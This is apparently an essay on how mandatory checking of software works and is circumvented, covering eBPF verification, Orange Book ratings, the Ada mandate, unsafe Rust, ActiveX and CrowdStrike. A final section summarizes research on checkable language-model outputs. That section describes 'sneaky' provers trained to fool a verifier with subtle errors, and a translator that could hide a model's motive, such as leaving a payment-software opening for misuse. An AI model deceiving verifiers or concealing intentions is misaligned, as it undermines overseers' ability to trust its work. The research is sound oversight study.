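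Turing's result doesn't strictly apply to eBPF, because eBPF programs have to finish. Trying every input would work in principle but take too long. A single 64-bit input has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values, which would take about 585 years to test at a billion per second, and the kernel has to accept or reject a program when someone loads it. The verifier therefore approximates, and it rejects programs that need too much exploration. In *VEP*, Wu, Feng and colleagues trace how the kernel's developers have relaxed these limits. For example, version 5.2 raised the maximum number of instructions from 4,096 to a million, and version 5.3 permitted loops with a fixed bound.

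### What developers do about rejections

When the eBPF verifier rejects a safe program, developers usually rewrite it. *Rex* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports 72 changes in the histories of three popular eBPF projects that were made to get safe programs past the verifier, along with two cases from research systems.

| What the developers did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Split or simplified a large program | 27 |
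| Steered the compiler towards code the verifier accepts | 22 |
| Restructured code so that the verifier could follow it | 15 |
| Worked around a bug in the verifier | 9 |
| Rewrote standard library functions | 1 |

One of the research systems speeds up Memcached, a program that keeps frequently used data in memory. Conceptually it needed two eBPF programs, but its developers had to split them into seven and limit the size of the data it could handle to stay within the kernel's limits, which have since grown. In Cilium, a widely used networking project, the compiler copied a pointer with a 32-bit instruction, so the verifier treated the pointer as an ordinary number. The developers replaced one line of C with hand-written assembly to prevent this.

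How often the verifier rejects safe programs is harder to measure, because programs that developers rewrite or abandon in private leave no record. In *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026) started from 936 reports of rejected programs and reproduced 235 of the rejections. In 191 cases the program had a bug. The other 44 programs, or 19%, had correct source code, and the fix belonged in the compiler (18), the environment (14) or the verifier (12). Counting only those 12, the verifier was at fault in 5% of the reproduced rejections. A working developer may see a higher rate, because the collection includes the kernel's own tests, many of which are written to be rejected.

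Established projects see almost no rejections because they have already adapted to the verifier. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026) reports that the unmodified verifier accepted all 2,229 Cilium configurations in a test suite. It also reports five safe programs that the verifier rejected because of code that could never run. Adding one quick test to the verifier, with no proofs, got all five accepted. Coverage looks nearly complete in Cilium because of the labour its developers put in.

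Language models have trouble with the verifier too. Zheng and colleagues asked three models to repair 75 rejected programs. None of the models was among the strongest of 2026. With the verifier's raw log, GLM 5.2 did best, fixing 28 programs at the first attempt, while the smallest model fixed none. The log shows where verification stopped, which is often far from the mistake in the program. When a tool pointed to the mistake instead, GLM 5.2 fixed 38 and the smallest model fixed 8. So part of the difficulty that seems to come from a strict checker comes from bad error messages.

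The kernel's developers have reached a similar conclusion. *BPF in the agentic era* (Alden, 2026) reports a talk in which Alexei Starovoitov, who maintains eBPF, said that writing eBPF code was the only task on which he had seen language models give up. *History log of /linux/kernel/bpf/diagnostics.c* (2026) records that a redesign of the error messages entered the kernel in August. Starovoitov also promised that ordinary Rust programs would pass the verifier within months, with run-time checks where it can't establish safety in advance. Touchstone also used run-time checks where it lacked a proof.

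### Prove It to the Kernel

*Prove It to the Kernel*, which won a best-paper award at the operating-systems conference SOSP in 2025, presents BCF, a system that keeps the kernel's verifier and adds proofs only where the verifier gets stuck. Sun (2025) describes BCF in *Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*, the message that offered it to the kernel's developers.

When a safety check fails, the kernel traces back through the instructions that produced the value being checked and records exactly what they compute, as a formula instead of a range. It uses this formula to build the statement "the program takes this path, and the check fails", which it sends to *user space*, where ordinary programs run outside the kernel. A solver there searches for a proof that the statement can't be true. The solver has more than 500,000 lines of code, but nobody has to trust it because the kernel checks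 the proof with about 5,000 lines of its own. The kernel then corrects its ranges and continues.

For the two records in the buffer, the proof has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. Its central step is that u + (800 − u) = 800. Other proofs are much longer than the idea behind them. In Sun's example, a nine-instruction program reduces an arbitrary number to its sign, either 0 or −1, and takes the bitwise AND of the result with −134, which gives either 0 or −134. The program then tests for −136. No input can pass this test, but the verifier rejects the program because of an error on the branch that would follow. Proving that the branch is unreachable took 715 steps and 17,244 bytes.

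Sun tested the system on 512 programs that the verifier had rejected, and the system accepted 403 (79%). The proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and the kernel checked the largest in about three seconds. Most checks are far quicker. Cai and colleagues found that 98.6% of the certificates they checked in the kernel took 12–13 microseconds each.

Some of these 512 programs are near-duplicates. Starovoitov asked how they related to the 1,588 files in the project's collection, and noted that many of the failures looked alike. Sun (2025) replied that he had removed files that led the verifier through the same analysis, but that some of the remaining ones came from the same source code compiled with different settings. Cai and colleagues found that 1,226 of all 1,588 files (77%) loaded, so including duplicates barely changes the rate. The programs were chosen because the verifier had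 rejected them, so the rate doesn't measure how common such programs are.

The bigger problem was in the checker. Sun had argued that it would be easy to maintain because its 50 rules are independent, and reported that automatic tools had found no memory errors. A year later, Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in it, including several memory errors. One rule, which simplifies a comparison between two products, is correct for ordinary whole numbers but can yield a false statement in 8-bit arithmetic, where 64 × 2 wraps around to −128. Since anything follows from a falsehood, Cai and colleagues could write a 13-step certificate that "proved" any program safe, and the kernel accepted it. Independent rules make a checker easier to read, but a single bad rule can still make it accept unsafe programs.

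Cai and colleagues replaced the checker with Keel, which comes with a Lean proof that it never accepts a false claim, that it handles memory safely and that it finishes in time proportional to the size of its input. Keel loads the same 1,226 files, rejects the forged certificates and is 1.3 times as fast overall. The proofs that connect its C code to the specification and bound its running time are about 65,000 lines long. Claude Code and Gemini helped write these proofs, and Lean checked them. Users still have to trust the rest of the verifier, including the part that writes the statement to be proved.

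### Where automatic checking took hold

All three platforms check shallow properties, such as whether a program's types match, its memory accesses stay in bounds or, for eBPF, it finishes. They don't check whether its output is correct. Each platform's designers write this specification once for all programs, but it can be hard to write. In *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF*, Fink (2026) proposes certificates that would supply loop invariants to the kernel, and calls the safety policy a central design problem because it has to cover every kernel function a program may call and be updated as the kernel changes.

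Tools also produce the evidence the checker needs. Java's compiler writes the stack maps, and BCF's solver writes the proofs. The system in *A Flow-Sensitive Refinement Type System for Verifying eBPF Programs* (Hamza and Zavalia, 2025) infers type certificates automatically outside the kernel. Wu and colleagues' system is a partial exception. It can also prove that an eBPF program does what its author intended, but the author then has to write much more detailed annotations by hand. An earlier eBPF project shipped general-purpose proofs, and Cai and colleagues report that the proofs became very large and the project disbanded.

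The third condition is control over where the code runs. Sun could change Java's compiler and file format together, and a program that fails the Linux verifier doesn't load. WebAssembly has no single owner, but the browser makers agreed on one standard, which has much the same effect for developers. Control was weaker on smart cards, because a card could accept any program with a trusted party's digital signature instead of checking the code. Leroy objected that this widened the trusted base and left it unclear who would be liable for a faulty program.

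Platform owners can also change what they check. Jia and colleagues would drop the verifier for large eBPF-style programs and rely on the Rust compiler plus a few run-time checks. In their tests this was as fast as eBPF and avoided the rewriting, but it meant trusting the whole Rust toolchain. A proposal for the Linux Plumbers Conference, LPC (2026), would let the kernel run native code and have the verifier check an eBPF program that simulates it. Applications ran up to 1.83 times as fast, which gives some idea of how much the checkable format itself can slow programs down.

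## When checking was required: compliance, waivers and ways round

Java, WebAssembly and Linux's eBPF block programs that fail their checks, but most regulators lack that control. When a government or a customer demands assurance without it, people can adopt the required method, get a waiver, comply in form only, or do the work where the check doesn't apply. Most mandates have produced a mixture of these responses.

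### The Orange Book

In August 1983 the US Defense Department published its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, nicknamed the Orange Book. Vendors could submit an operating system to a centre inside the National Security Agency, which rated it D (minimal protection), C1, C2, B1, B2, B3 or A1, the highest class. C2 required familiar controls such as file permissions and a log of users' actions. From B1 upwards, a system also had to enforce *mandatory* security, which stops a program that handles secret data from writing it anywhere a user with a lower clearance could read it. For A1, the vendor also had to show, partly by machine-assisted proof, that the system's design specification agreed with a formal model of security.

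Even A1 didn't require any proof about the code. Lipner (2015) recalls in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* that the drafts included a class A2, which required proof down to the source code. The final text reduced this to a speculative section called "beyond A1". Proving code was too slow at the time. Specialists on one early project verified two to six lines per working day, and probably fewer than 200 people could do such work.

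The centre expected vendors to start at C2 and move to higher ratings as demand grew. Lipner's yearly figures, which count new versions of a product separately, add up to 76 evaluations between 1984 and 1998. Of these, 33 were at C1 or C2, 28 at B1, 11 at B2 or B3, and only four at A1.

### Digital's VAX security kernel

Digital Equipment Corporation, then a leading computer maker, conceived a security kernel for its VAX machines in 1981 and intended it to meet class A1. A prototype was running by 1984, and full field tests with outside users began in late 1989. The kernel had almost 50,000 executable statements. Its developers were confident that it could earn an A1 rating, although they never completed the top-level formal specification, which would have been over 12,000 lines long. Digital cancelled the project in 1990 without selling a copy.

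Lipner, who managed the group and took the decision, attributes it to an insufficient market. The people involved also gave more specific reasons:

- US export rules for B3 and A1 systems were so strict that they threatened sales even to NATO allies.
- The VAX model the kernel ran on was near the end of its life, and was slow and expensive beside newer ones.
- The team had left out support for Ethernet, the standard local network, to save time, and potential users complained.
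- Customers were moving from large shared computers to individual workstations.

Digital had plans to deal with these problems but doubted that sales would repay the expense, though some of the developers thought there were enough buyers.

The formal work was part of the reason the product took eight years to reach field tests, and a product that takes that long is likely to miss its market, though nobody cited the proof itself as the obstacle. The US government wanted vendors to seek the rating, but its export rules penalized products that had it.

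Honeywell finished an A1 system, SCOMP, the first to earn the rating. It sold fewer than 30 copies and never broke even. When Honeywell planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that A1 would enlarge the market by 5% at best compared with B3, so the company dropped the formal work and aimed for B3. According to people in the industry, government buyers had reduced the incentive by issuing requests for proposals that implied strong security and then waiving or weakening the requirements.

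### Compliance at the lower classes

A 1987 policy required agencies that processed national security information to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92". It largely succeeded. According to Lipner, most vendors put their standard operating systems through a C2 evaluation, until government customers could hardly buy one that hadn't been evaluated. The features that C2 required are common today, though he leaves open whether vendors would have added them anyway.

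Vendors disagreed about how much overhead was tolerable. IBM's security product RACF received only a C1 rating in 1984, apparently because it didn't ensure that new files were free of data left over from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought this control would slow the system too much. A competing product, ACF2, included it and earned the higher C2 rating at about the same time.

Some vendors complied only in form. The Orange Book asked for little design documentation at C2, but by the mid-1980s evaluators insisted on more. Vendors hired people to write documents that satisfied the evaluators but that their own developers didn't use. In 1996 the C2 rating of Microsoft's Windows NT applied only to a stand-alone machine with its floppy drives disabled, which is not how most offices used it. When independent researchers began publishing flaws in commercial products in the late 1990s, evaluated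 products fared no better under attack than others. In 2014 the centre's successor concluded that broad evaluations of operating systems didn't improve security enough to justify their cost.

The formal model behind the higher classes had problems too. In an experiment with military e-mail, the Naval Research Laboratory found that a system built on the model was almost unusable. Practical systems therefore exempted "trusted processes" from the rules, which undermined the model's soundness. In 1985 the laboratory's John McLean described a hypothetical system that answered every request by downgrading all its data to the lowest level of secrecy. He argued that it still satisfied the model's basic theorem. Whether this refutes the model is disputed, but it illustrates how a proof can be valid without showing that a system is secure.

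### The Ada mandate

The US Defense Department also imposed a much weaker kind of checking on far more software. It had commissioned the programming language Ada in the 1970s, when its systems used an estimated 450 languages and dialects. An Ada compiler rejects many type errors, and the compiled program checks array indexes and number ranges as it runs. The department required Ada for new mission-critical systems from 1983 and extended the rule to most of its software in 1987. A project could get a waiver if another approved language would be more cost-effective over the system's lifetime.

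The National Research Council's *Ada and Beyond* (1997), which the department had requested, found that the services had granted only 31 waivers since 1992. But C, which was never on the approved list, accounted for 22% of the mission-critical code written in conventional programming languages by 1994, and C++ for another 3%, compared with 33% for Ada. Some of the C code may have been older than the rule, and software that contractors maintained themselves needed no waiver. The Council still concluded that many projects had "ignored or manipulated" the policy, so the low number of waivers was a poor measure of compliance.

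Asking for a waiver looked riskier than going without one. The authorities granted most requests, but managers feared that asking would reflect badly on them. Route Fifty's *Unlock Ada's grip on DOD, report urges* (1996) reported that no Pentagon official had cracked down on developers who skipped the process. The National Research Council added that the offices in charge lacked the expertise to assess all the requests that full compliance would have produced. The process also treated each system as a whole, so a project with a new flight program and an old simulator written in C was encouraged to write everything in Ada or seek a waiver for the whole system.

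Some projects complied and lost capability as a result. They used Ada where another language would have been cheaper, or passed up good tools for building graphical interfaces because the tools didn't produce Ada code. Commercial components usually came with an interface for C, while the Ada interface often arrived months or years later and cost more. Programmers also had reason to avoid Ada, because job advertisements rarely mentioned it. In the advertisements of two large newspapers in March and April 1996, Ada made up fewer than 3% of more than 1,000 references to languages and tools, while C and C++ each made up over 23%.

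The mandate still partly succeeded. The department owned about 50 million lines of Ada in its weapons and command systems, and the National Research Council judged that Ada gave such software higher quality at a lower lifetime cost. The council admitted that the available data weren't enough to show this without expert judgement, and its committee included people from two firms that sold Ada products. It recommended keeping the requirement for warfighting software and dropping it elsewhere. The department was planning to cut its annual support for Ada from $10 million to almost nothing, so the council also told it to spend about $15 million a year on Ada's tools and users or abandon the requirement altogether.

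Emmett Paige, the assistant secretary responsible, ended the general Ada mandate in April 1997 with the Department of Defense memorandum *Use of the Ada Programming Language* (1997). The trade journalist John Keller had earlier reported that a marketing executive at Rational Software, an Ada vendor, thought the change might even help Ada, because many engineers were hostile to the language for being compulsory.

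### Unsafe code in Rust and Java

Rust, a newer language for systems software, has the exemption built in. Its compiler rejects programs that it can't show to be free of certain memory errors, including some safe ones. For instance, it rejects a simple function that splits a list in two and returns both halves for editing, because it can't verify that the halves don't overlap. A programmer can write such a function using a block marked `unsafe`, where the compiler allows a few extra operations, such as following a raw pointer, and the programmer is responsible for their safety. This is an *escape hatch*, a permitted way to switch off the check for part of a system.

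Several studies have counted how many *crates*, Rust's published packages, use `unsafe`. In *Is Rust Used Safely by Software Developers?* (2020), Evans, Campbell and Soffa counted the `unsafe` markings in about 15,000 crates that still compiled and traced which safe functions relied on unsafe ones. In *How Do Programmers Use Unsafe Rust?*, Astrauskas, Matheja and colleagues tried to compile the latest version of every crate in the public repository and queried the compiler's internal form of the code. *Is unsafe an Achilles' Heel?* (2023) and the Rust Foundation's *Unsafe Rust in the Wild* give later counts.

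| Date of the code | Crates counted | Crates using `unsafe` directly |
|---|---|---|
| September 2018 | About 15,000 | 29% |
| January 2020 | 31,867 | 23.6% |
| January 2023 | 103,516 | 20.8% |
| May 2024 | About 127,000 | 19.1% |

The counts used different methods, so the exact rate of decline is not reliable. The share of crates with unsafe code has probably fallen, but their number more than tripled, from 7,507 in the 2020 count to 24,362 in the 2024 count. Astrauskas and colleagues suggest that the share fell early on because many new crates are applications that don't need the exemption, and because Rust developers have made an organised effort to remove unsafe code.

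Direct use also understates how much software depends on unsafe code. According to Reid's notes on the study by Evans and colleagues, over 50% of the roughly 500 crates that accounted for 90% of downloads used unsafe code directly. *A Mixed-Methods Study on the Implications of Unsafe Rust* (2024) reports that another 38% of crates contained no unsafe code but depended, directly or indirectly, on crates that did.

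The Java class `sun.misc.Unsafe` let Sun's own library code read and write raw memory without the usual checks. It wasn't meant for outside programmers, but they used it too. In *Use at Your Own Risk* (2015), Mastrangelo, Ponzanelli and colleagues searched the compiled code of 86,479 Java packages from Maven Central, the main public repository. Only about 1% used the class directly, but about 25% depended on a package that did. Oracle, which had taken over Java from Sun, couldn't remove the class without breaking much of that software, so it first provided replacements that check memory bounds and then, in 2024, marked the old memory functions for removal.

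### Does a marked exit concentrate review?

Rust's defenders argue that the exemption is harmless or nearly so because it is small and visible. The Rust Foundation points out that a programmer has to ask for it explicitly, it covers only a marked block, and most of the compiler's checks still apply inside. If something goes wrong, reviewers know where to look. A well-written crate also hides its unsafe blocks behind functions that safe programs can call without risk.

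Astrauskas and colleagues found that programmers mostly keep unsafe code small. In 92.3% of crates, at most a tenth of the code was unsafe, and three-quarters of unsafe blocks compiled to 21 or fewer basic instructions (a block that only calls an empty function twice compiles to 12). But they also explain that reviewers have to check any safe code that could break an assumption an unsafe block relies on. If a block relies on a stored length being correct, for example, any safe function that can change that length can cause a memory error.

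By far the most common reason for unsafe code was to call software written in other languages. Such calls can go wrong even when the Rust code looks harmless. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (Momeu and Sen, 2026) describes an example in `ssh2`, a crate that lets Rust programs use a C library for secure connections. One of its functions returns text stored in memory that the C library frees on the next call to that function. A program that calls it twice and then prints the first result reads freed memory. The program contains no unsafe code, and the compiler accepts it because the function's type wrongly indicates that the text remains valid after the second call.

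Momeu and Sen had AI agents audit 19 widely used crates, most of which connect Rust to C or C++ libraries. The agents found 213 bugs that break Rust's guarantees, and a program written entirely in safe Rust could trigger all but 22 of them. The bugs included memory errors in the crates for OpenSSL, which handles encryption, and SQLite, a common database. Maintainers were told of 78 findings, including some less serious defects, and had fixed 24 of them. In another test, a single audit identified 28 pieces of unsafe code that a crate didn't need, each with a patch that removed the code and passed the crate's tests.

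Those crates are probably worse than average, because they cross the boundary between languages so often. *UnsafeChecker* (2026) describes an automatic scan of over 100,000 crates. Manual checks of about 10,000 randomly chosen crates found potential bugs in 83. If a fifth of that sample used `unsafe`, those 83 are about 4% of the crates that did, though the tool can't detect every kind of bug.

So the marking makes review easier without ensuring that anyone does it. Hundreds of bugs remained in some of the crates that most deserved attention, until AI audits found them at a median cost of less than $50 per audit. The developers of Tock, an operating system written in Rust, kept the amount of unsafe code in its kernel steady for a decade while the kernel grew. But *Tock* (2026) reports that this took continuous maintenance, and that early developers, who had little guidance, left many unsafe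 passages that were hard to understand and remove.

### ActiveX: a signature in place of a check

In the mid-1990s, browser users could choose between checked and unchecked code. A Java applet was a small program that the browser verified and then ran in a sandbox, where it could not normally read the user's files. Microsoft's ActiveX controls, introduced in 1996, were ordinary Windows code that could do anything the user could. Internet Explorer displayed a digital signature naming the control's publisher and asked the user whether to install the control, but it did not check what the control did.

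A programmer named Fred McLain soon showed that a signed control could still be harmful. He obtained a valid signing certificate and used it to publish, under his own name, a control that shut down the visitor's computer. In early 1997 the Chaos Computer Club, a German hacker group, presented a control that could add a bank transfer to the pending payments in the accounting program Quicken.

Developers still had good reasons to use ActiveX, which ran at full speed, could reach every Windows function and let them reuse existing code. Java's designers faced the same demand for power, and in 1997 they began letting signed applets leave the sandbox if the user trusted the signer. Sandboxed applets weren't perfectly safe either, because early Java systems had many bugs in their trusted code. Browsers eventually abandoned both, and web developers moved to JavaScript and later WebAssembly, which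 run inside the browser's restrictions and don't depend on the user's judgement of a publisher.

### CrowdStrike: unchecked content in a certified driver

On 19 July 2024 about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed, by Microsoft's estimate, after the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update. Its Falcon software includes a driver that runs inside the Windows kernel, where one bad memory access can crash the whole computer. Microsoft had certified the driver under a programme that relies on testing, not proof. The faulty update didn't change the driver, so CrowdStrike could release it without a new certification.

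CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how this happened. The company releases new versions of the software fairly slowly, but it also sends out "Rapid Response Content", data files that tell the installed software which new attacks to look for. An interpreter in the software reads these files and compares their criteria with what is happening on the machine.

In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a template for detecting attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. The template had 21 input fields, but the software supplied only 20 values. This caused no problems for months, because every file had a wildcard in field 21, so the interpreter never looked up the missing value. The files of 19 July included a criterion other than a wildcard for that field, and the interpreter crashed Windows when it tried to read a twenty-first value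 from a list of 20.

CrowdStrike's own checker for these files, the Content Validator, passed the faulty one because it was built on the false assumption that the software would supply 21 values. The interpreter also lacked a bounds test. CrowdStrike added one within a week and began to release content in stages instead of to all customers at once.

This bypassed the certification, though nobody broke a rule or tried to avoid it. Attack methods change from day to day, and certifying every content file would have made Falcon less useful against them, so the designers put the part that changes quickly into data. That data could crash the certified driver, so the driver's certification could not establish that the two were safe together.

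### What separates the outcomes

| Requirement | Main response | Who paid for compliance | Easiest alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange Book, A1 | Few attempts; buyers waived or diluted demands | The vendor, years before any sale | Products in lower classes |
| Orange Book, C2 | Adopted, partly in form only | The vendor | Few, once most agencies had to buy C2 |
| Ada | Adopted in many weapons, often bypassed elsewhere | The individual project | C and commercial software |
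| Rust's memory rules | Adopted, with marked exemptions | The programmer, helped by the compiler | An `unsafe` block |
| Java's applet sandbox | Bypassed | The developer, who lost functions | ActiveX or a signed applet |
| Windows driver certification | Adopted for the driver, bypassed for content | The driver's maker | Data files |

People complied most readily when those who did the work also got the reward. A C2 rating gave vendors access to government customers, whereas Honeywell could expect an A1 rating to enlarge its market by at most 5%. Ada was supposed to save the Defense Department money over decades of maintenance, but project managers faced the delays and missing tools immediately. The National Research Council recommended positive incentives for this reason. Aircraft makers had a stronger motive to wait for CompCert's qualification, because qualification earned them certification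 credit.

People may avoid a requirement if they have an attractive alternative, even when complying brings real benefits. C had more tools, components and programmers than Ada, and ActiveX offered functions that the Java sandbox blocked. Rust's `unsafe` is just as easy to turn to, but most crates don't use it, probably because safe code is enough for most tasks and the compiler checks it automatically.

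How fast a system changes matters because evidence about one version may not apply to the next. The VAX kernel's market had changed before the kernel was ready, and CrowdStrike's content changed too fast for the driver's certification process. A check that takes seconds, like the Rust compiler's, can keep up with such changes, but one that takes months gives developers a reason to move the fastest-changing parts to where the check doesn't cover them.

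These conclusions rest on a skewed set of cases. Digital's kernel is well documented because its developers wrote about it, while companies that considered A1 and never started left little record. CrowdStrike became famous for one file that crashed millions of machines, but earlier files built on the same template had worked. Successful requirements, such as Java's stack maps, also attract little attention. The cases are therefore better evidence of how people get round a requirement than of how often they do. The Rust counts are the most complete, since they cover a whole public repository, but they leave out code that companies keep private.

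## What language models lose when their solutions must be checkable

Researchers can measure the loss from checkability more directly in language models than in operating systems or aircraft software. They train one copy of a model only to get answers right, train another to get them right in a form a weaker checker can follow, and compare the two. Kirchner and colleagues did this at OpenAI in 2024 with grade-school math problems, and later work on the legibility tax builds on their result.

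In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), OpenAI researchers first trained a model only for correctness. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, worked each question in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, even when the final answer was right. Human contractors who had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimized ones. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model couldn't solve reliably, where a check would have been most useful.

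### The prover-verifier game

To keep solutions readable, Kirchner and colleagues trained a large prover against a small verifier. Both came from the GPT-4 family, and in the main experiment the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Each round of training had three steps:

1. The verifier compares correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem and learns to give the correct ones higher scores.
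2. The prover writes solutions to a separate set of problems in one of two roles, picked at random. In the "helpful" role, it earns reward for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns reward for solutions that are wrong and convince the verifier.
3. The prover's new solutions join the training data for the next round's verifier, which starts afresh. A trick that fooled the old verifier is now a labelled example of a wrong solution, so the sneaky prover has to find a different one.

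The prover's reward depends on V′, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for its batch. If V′ is zero or negative, the reward is −1. If V′ is positive, the reward is V′ when the solution's correctness fits the prover's role and −V′ when it doesn't. The helpful prover therefore loses reward for a convincing wrong answer.

The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler over the rounds. In one late example, two flatmates want to paint 1,150 square feet, and a $50 gallon of paint covers 400. The sneaky solution has the correct total area but gives 1150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. This error raises the number of gallons needed from three to four and each flatmate's share from $75 to $100.

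Kirchner and colleagues prove that, in an idealized version of the game with these incentives, perfect completeness and soundness hold exactly when the game is in equilibrium. Completeness means that the helpful prover's solutions are all correct and the verifier accepts them all. Soundness means that no sneaky prover can get a wrong solution accepted. In equilibrium, the verifier commits to a strategy first, the provers respond as well as they can, and nobody gains by changing strategy. The proof assumes that a prover can be any function from problems to solutions. Real networks are more limited, and training is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

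Small changes to the reward can stop the prover-verifier game from working. With a reward that put correctness ahead of persuasiveness, the helpful and sneaky provers developed different writing styles. A tiny model could tell the two provers apart throughout training, so the verifier could probably score well by recognizing the style without finding the error.

### A loss of about twenty points

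The checkable model solved about 60% of the problems, and the model trained only for correctness solved about 80%. OpenAI says the checkable model kept half of the improvement that training for correctness brings, which would put the starting model near 40%. In the main test, 75 contractors made almost 16,000 judgements and found the checkable model's final solutions as easy to judge as the starting model's.

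If every correct answer is worth the same, p in the earlier accounting is 60/80 = 0.75, compared with about 0.98 for Bartok's typed code. The share of wrong answers doubles from 20% to 40%.

The result also depends on how strong the verifier is.

| Verifier's compute as a share of the prover's | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training, a weak prover and poor legibility |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | The helpful prover improves, and the verifier becomes harder to fool |
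| Equal | A strong prover but poor legibility, and the verifier stops becoming harder to fool |

Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very small verifier can't follow the solutions at all, while the sneaky prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier much like itself. They didn't tune the training for each verifier size, so poor settings may explain part of the pattern. Still, the pattern suggests that a small loss of accuracy can be a bad sign, because a developer who used an equally strong model as the checker might report almost no loss even though people would still struggle to follow the solutions.

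The 20-point figure is a poor guide to what a current model would lose. It comes from a single set of easy problems with known answers. The model trained only for correctness was also an extreme comparison, since stopping its training earlier would have given somewhat less accurate but more readable solutions. And the model trained to write checkable solutions had to use the same text to work out the answer and to convince the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues thought this might have exaggerated the loss, and suggested having a second model write the explanation.

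### A separate translator

Yegon Kim and Juho Lee tried this in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026). They first trained a solver only for correctness and then froze it. A translator then learned to rewrite each of the solver's solutions for a small verifier, while a sneaky translator argued for wrong answers. If s(x) is the solver's solution to problem x, τ(s(x)) the translation and v the verifier's score, between 0 and 1, the ideal conditions are:

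- Faithfulness: τ(s(x)) gives the same final answer as s(x).
- Completeness: if τ(s(x)) is correct, then v(x, τ(s(x))) = 1.
- Soundness: for every x and every possible text z, if z gives a wrong answer to x, then v(x, z) = 0.

Completeness now requires only that the verifier accept correct answers, not that the answers be correct. "Faithfulness" is also much weaker here than in discussions of chain of thought, because it concerns only the final answer, not the process that produced it.

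On 1,024 test problems, the solver got 57.0% right and the translations got 56.9%, a difference of one problem. Kim and Lee also used a close variant of the OpenAI method to train a single model to both solve and convince. It got only 22.3% right, or 39% of the solver's score. This loss is much larger than in the original experiment, so the size of the loss depends on the models and the training.

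The comparison doesn't prove that the split itself removed the tax. The single model had to write its proof without any working beforehand, which Kim and Lee say may have been another main cause of its poor score. If so, one model that reasons privately and then writes up its solution might also avoid most of the loss.

The experiment was also small. The solver and translator were both versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, a 2023 model that solved under 10% of the problems before training. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check, and one of their published samples gives reason to doubt it. The problem says that people borrowed 42 books from a library yesterday and three times as many today, and asks for the total. After eight rounds, the faithful translator computes 3 × 42 = 126 and then states the answer, 168, without showing that 42 + 126 = 168.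 The sneaky translator shows the same steps and answers 126. A reader has to do the missing addition to tell which answer is right.

### Checking a result and auditing a motive

The translator also rewrites the solver's wrong solutions. The solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems, and the translator kept its answer 99.8% of the time. In theory, the game rewards the translator for making those wrong answers convincing. In practice, Kim and Lee softened this by penalizing wrong answers that convinced the verifier more than average, although they penalized below-average scores even more. The quality of the check therefore depends on the verifier, because the translator is not required to correct or withhold a wrong answer.

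When checking a result, it doesn't matter who wrote the argument or whether it reflects how the solver worked. Suppose a solver model proposes a change to a bank's payment software, and a translator writes an argument that the changed software can't send a payment twice. If each step of the argument is valid, the conclusion holds even if the solver found the change by trial and error.

It matters a great deal if the bank wants to know why the model chose that change over another. The model may have picked it because it passed the tests, or because it left an opening for later misuse. Kim and Lee prompted the translator to keep the solver's reasoning, but the reward depended only on whether the final answer was the same and how the verifier scored the text. A translator trained this way could leave out an inconvenient motive without lowering its reward.

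An auditor could instead read the solver's original working, which the split between solver and translator leaves unchanged. Kirchner and colleagues warn that training a chain of thought to look good may encourage a model to hide its intentions. A separate translator lets developers train the explanation without putting that pressure on the solver's reasoning.

### Models trained to prove their answers

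A learned verifier offers no guarantee against a cleverer prover. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, instead trained models to convince a fixed verifier that people wrote by hand and proved sound. For some small error s, every possible prover, every input x and every wrong output y must satisfy

Pr[the verifier accepts y for x] ≤ s

This holds however much computing power the prover has. The model only has to succeed on most inputs. It is "β-self-proving" if the verifier accepts its answer with probability at least β on inputs drawn from a given distribution, which means that a fraction of at least β − s of its answers must be correct. A user doesn't have to rely on this average for a particular answer, because the verifier can test that answer.

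Their experiment had a model find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 30 and 42, the model supplies the answer, 6, along with the numbers 3 and −2, and the verifier computes 3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6. Any number that divides both 30 and 42 also divides the left-hand side, so it divides 6 and can't be larger than 6. Since 6 divides both, it must be the greatest common divisor. No wrong answer can pass this check, so s is 0.

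| Training | Correct | Correct and proved | Correct but unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – | – |
| Answers with proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% | 38.5% |
| The same, then rewards for accepted proofs | 98.9% | 78.3% | 20.6% |
| Answers with proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% | 2.6% |

Measuring only accuracy would miss most of the loss. In the second row, accuracy falls by one point, but a user who accepted only proved answers would lose nearly 40 points. Even with the best method, that user would get correct answers 96.0% of the time instead of 99.8%. Of the 3.8 points lost, 1.2 come from lower accuracy and 2.6 from correct answers without a valid proof. The OpenAI figure also omits this second kind of loss, because 60% is the share of problems the checkable model solved, whether or not the verifier accepted its solution.

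The method worked much better when Amit and colleagues included steps of Euclid's algorithm in the training examples. This algorithm is the standard procedure for finding the divisor and the two multipliers. The trained models also proved answers for pairs that needed more steps than any example showed, so they hadn't merely learned to copy out the procedure.

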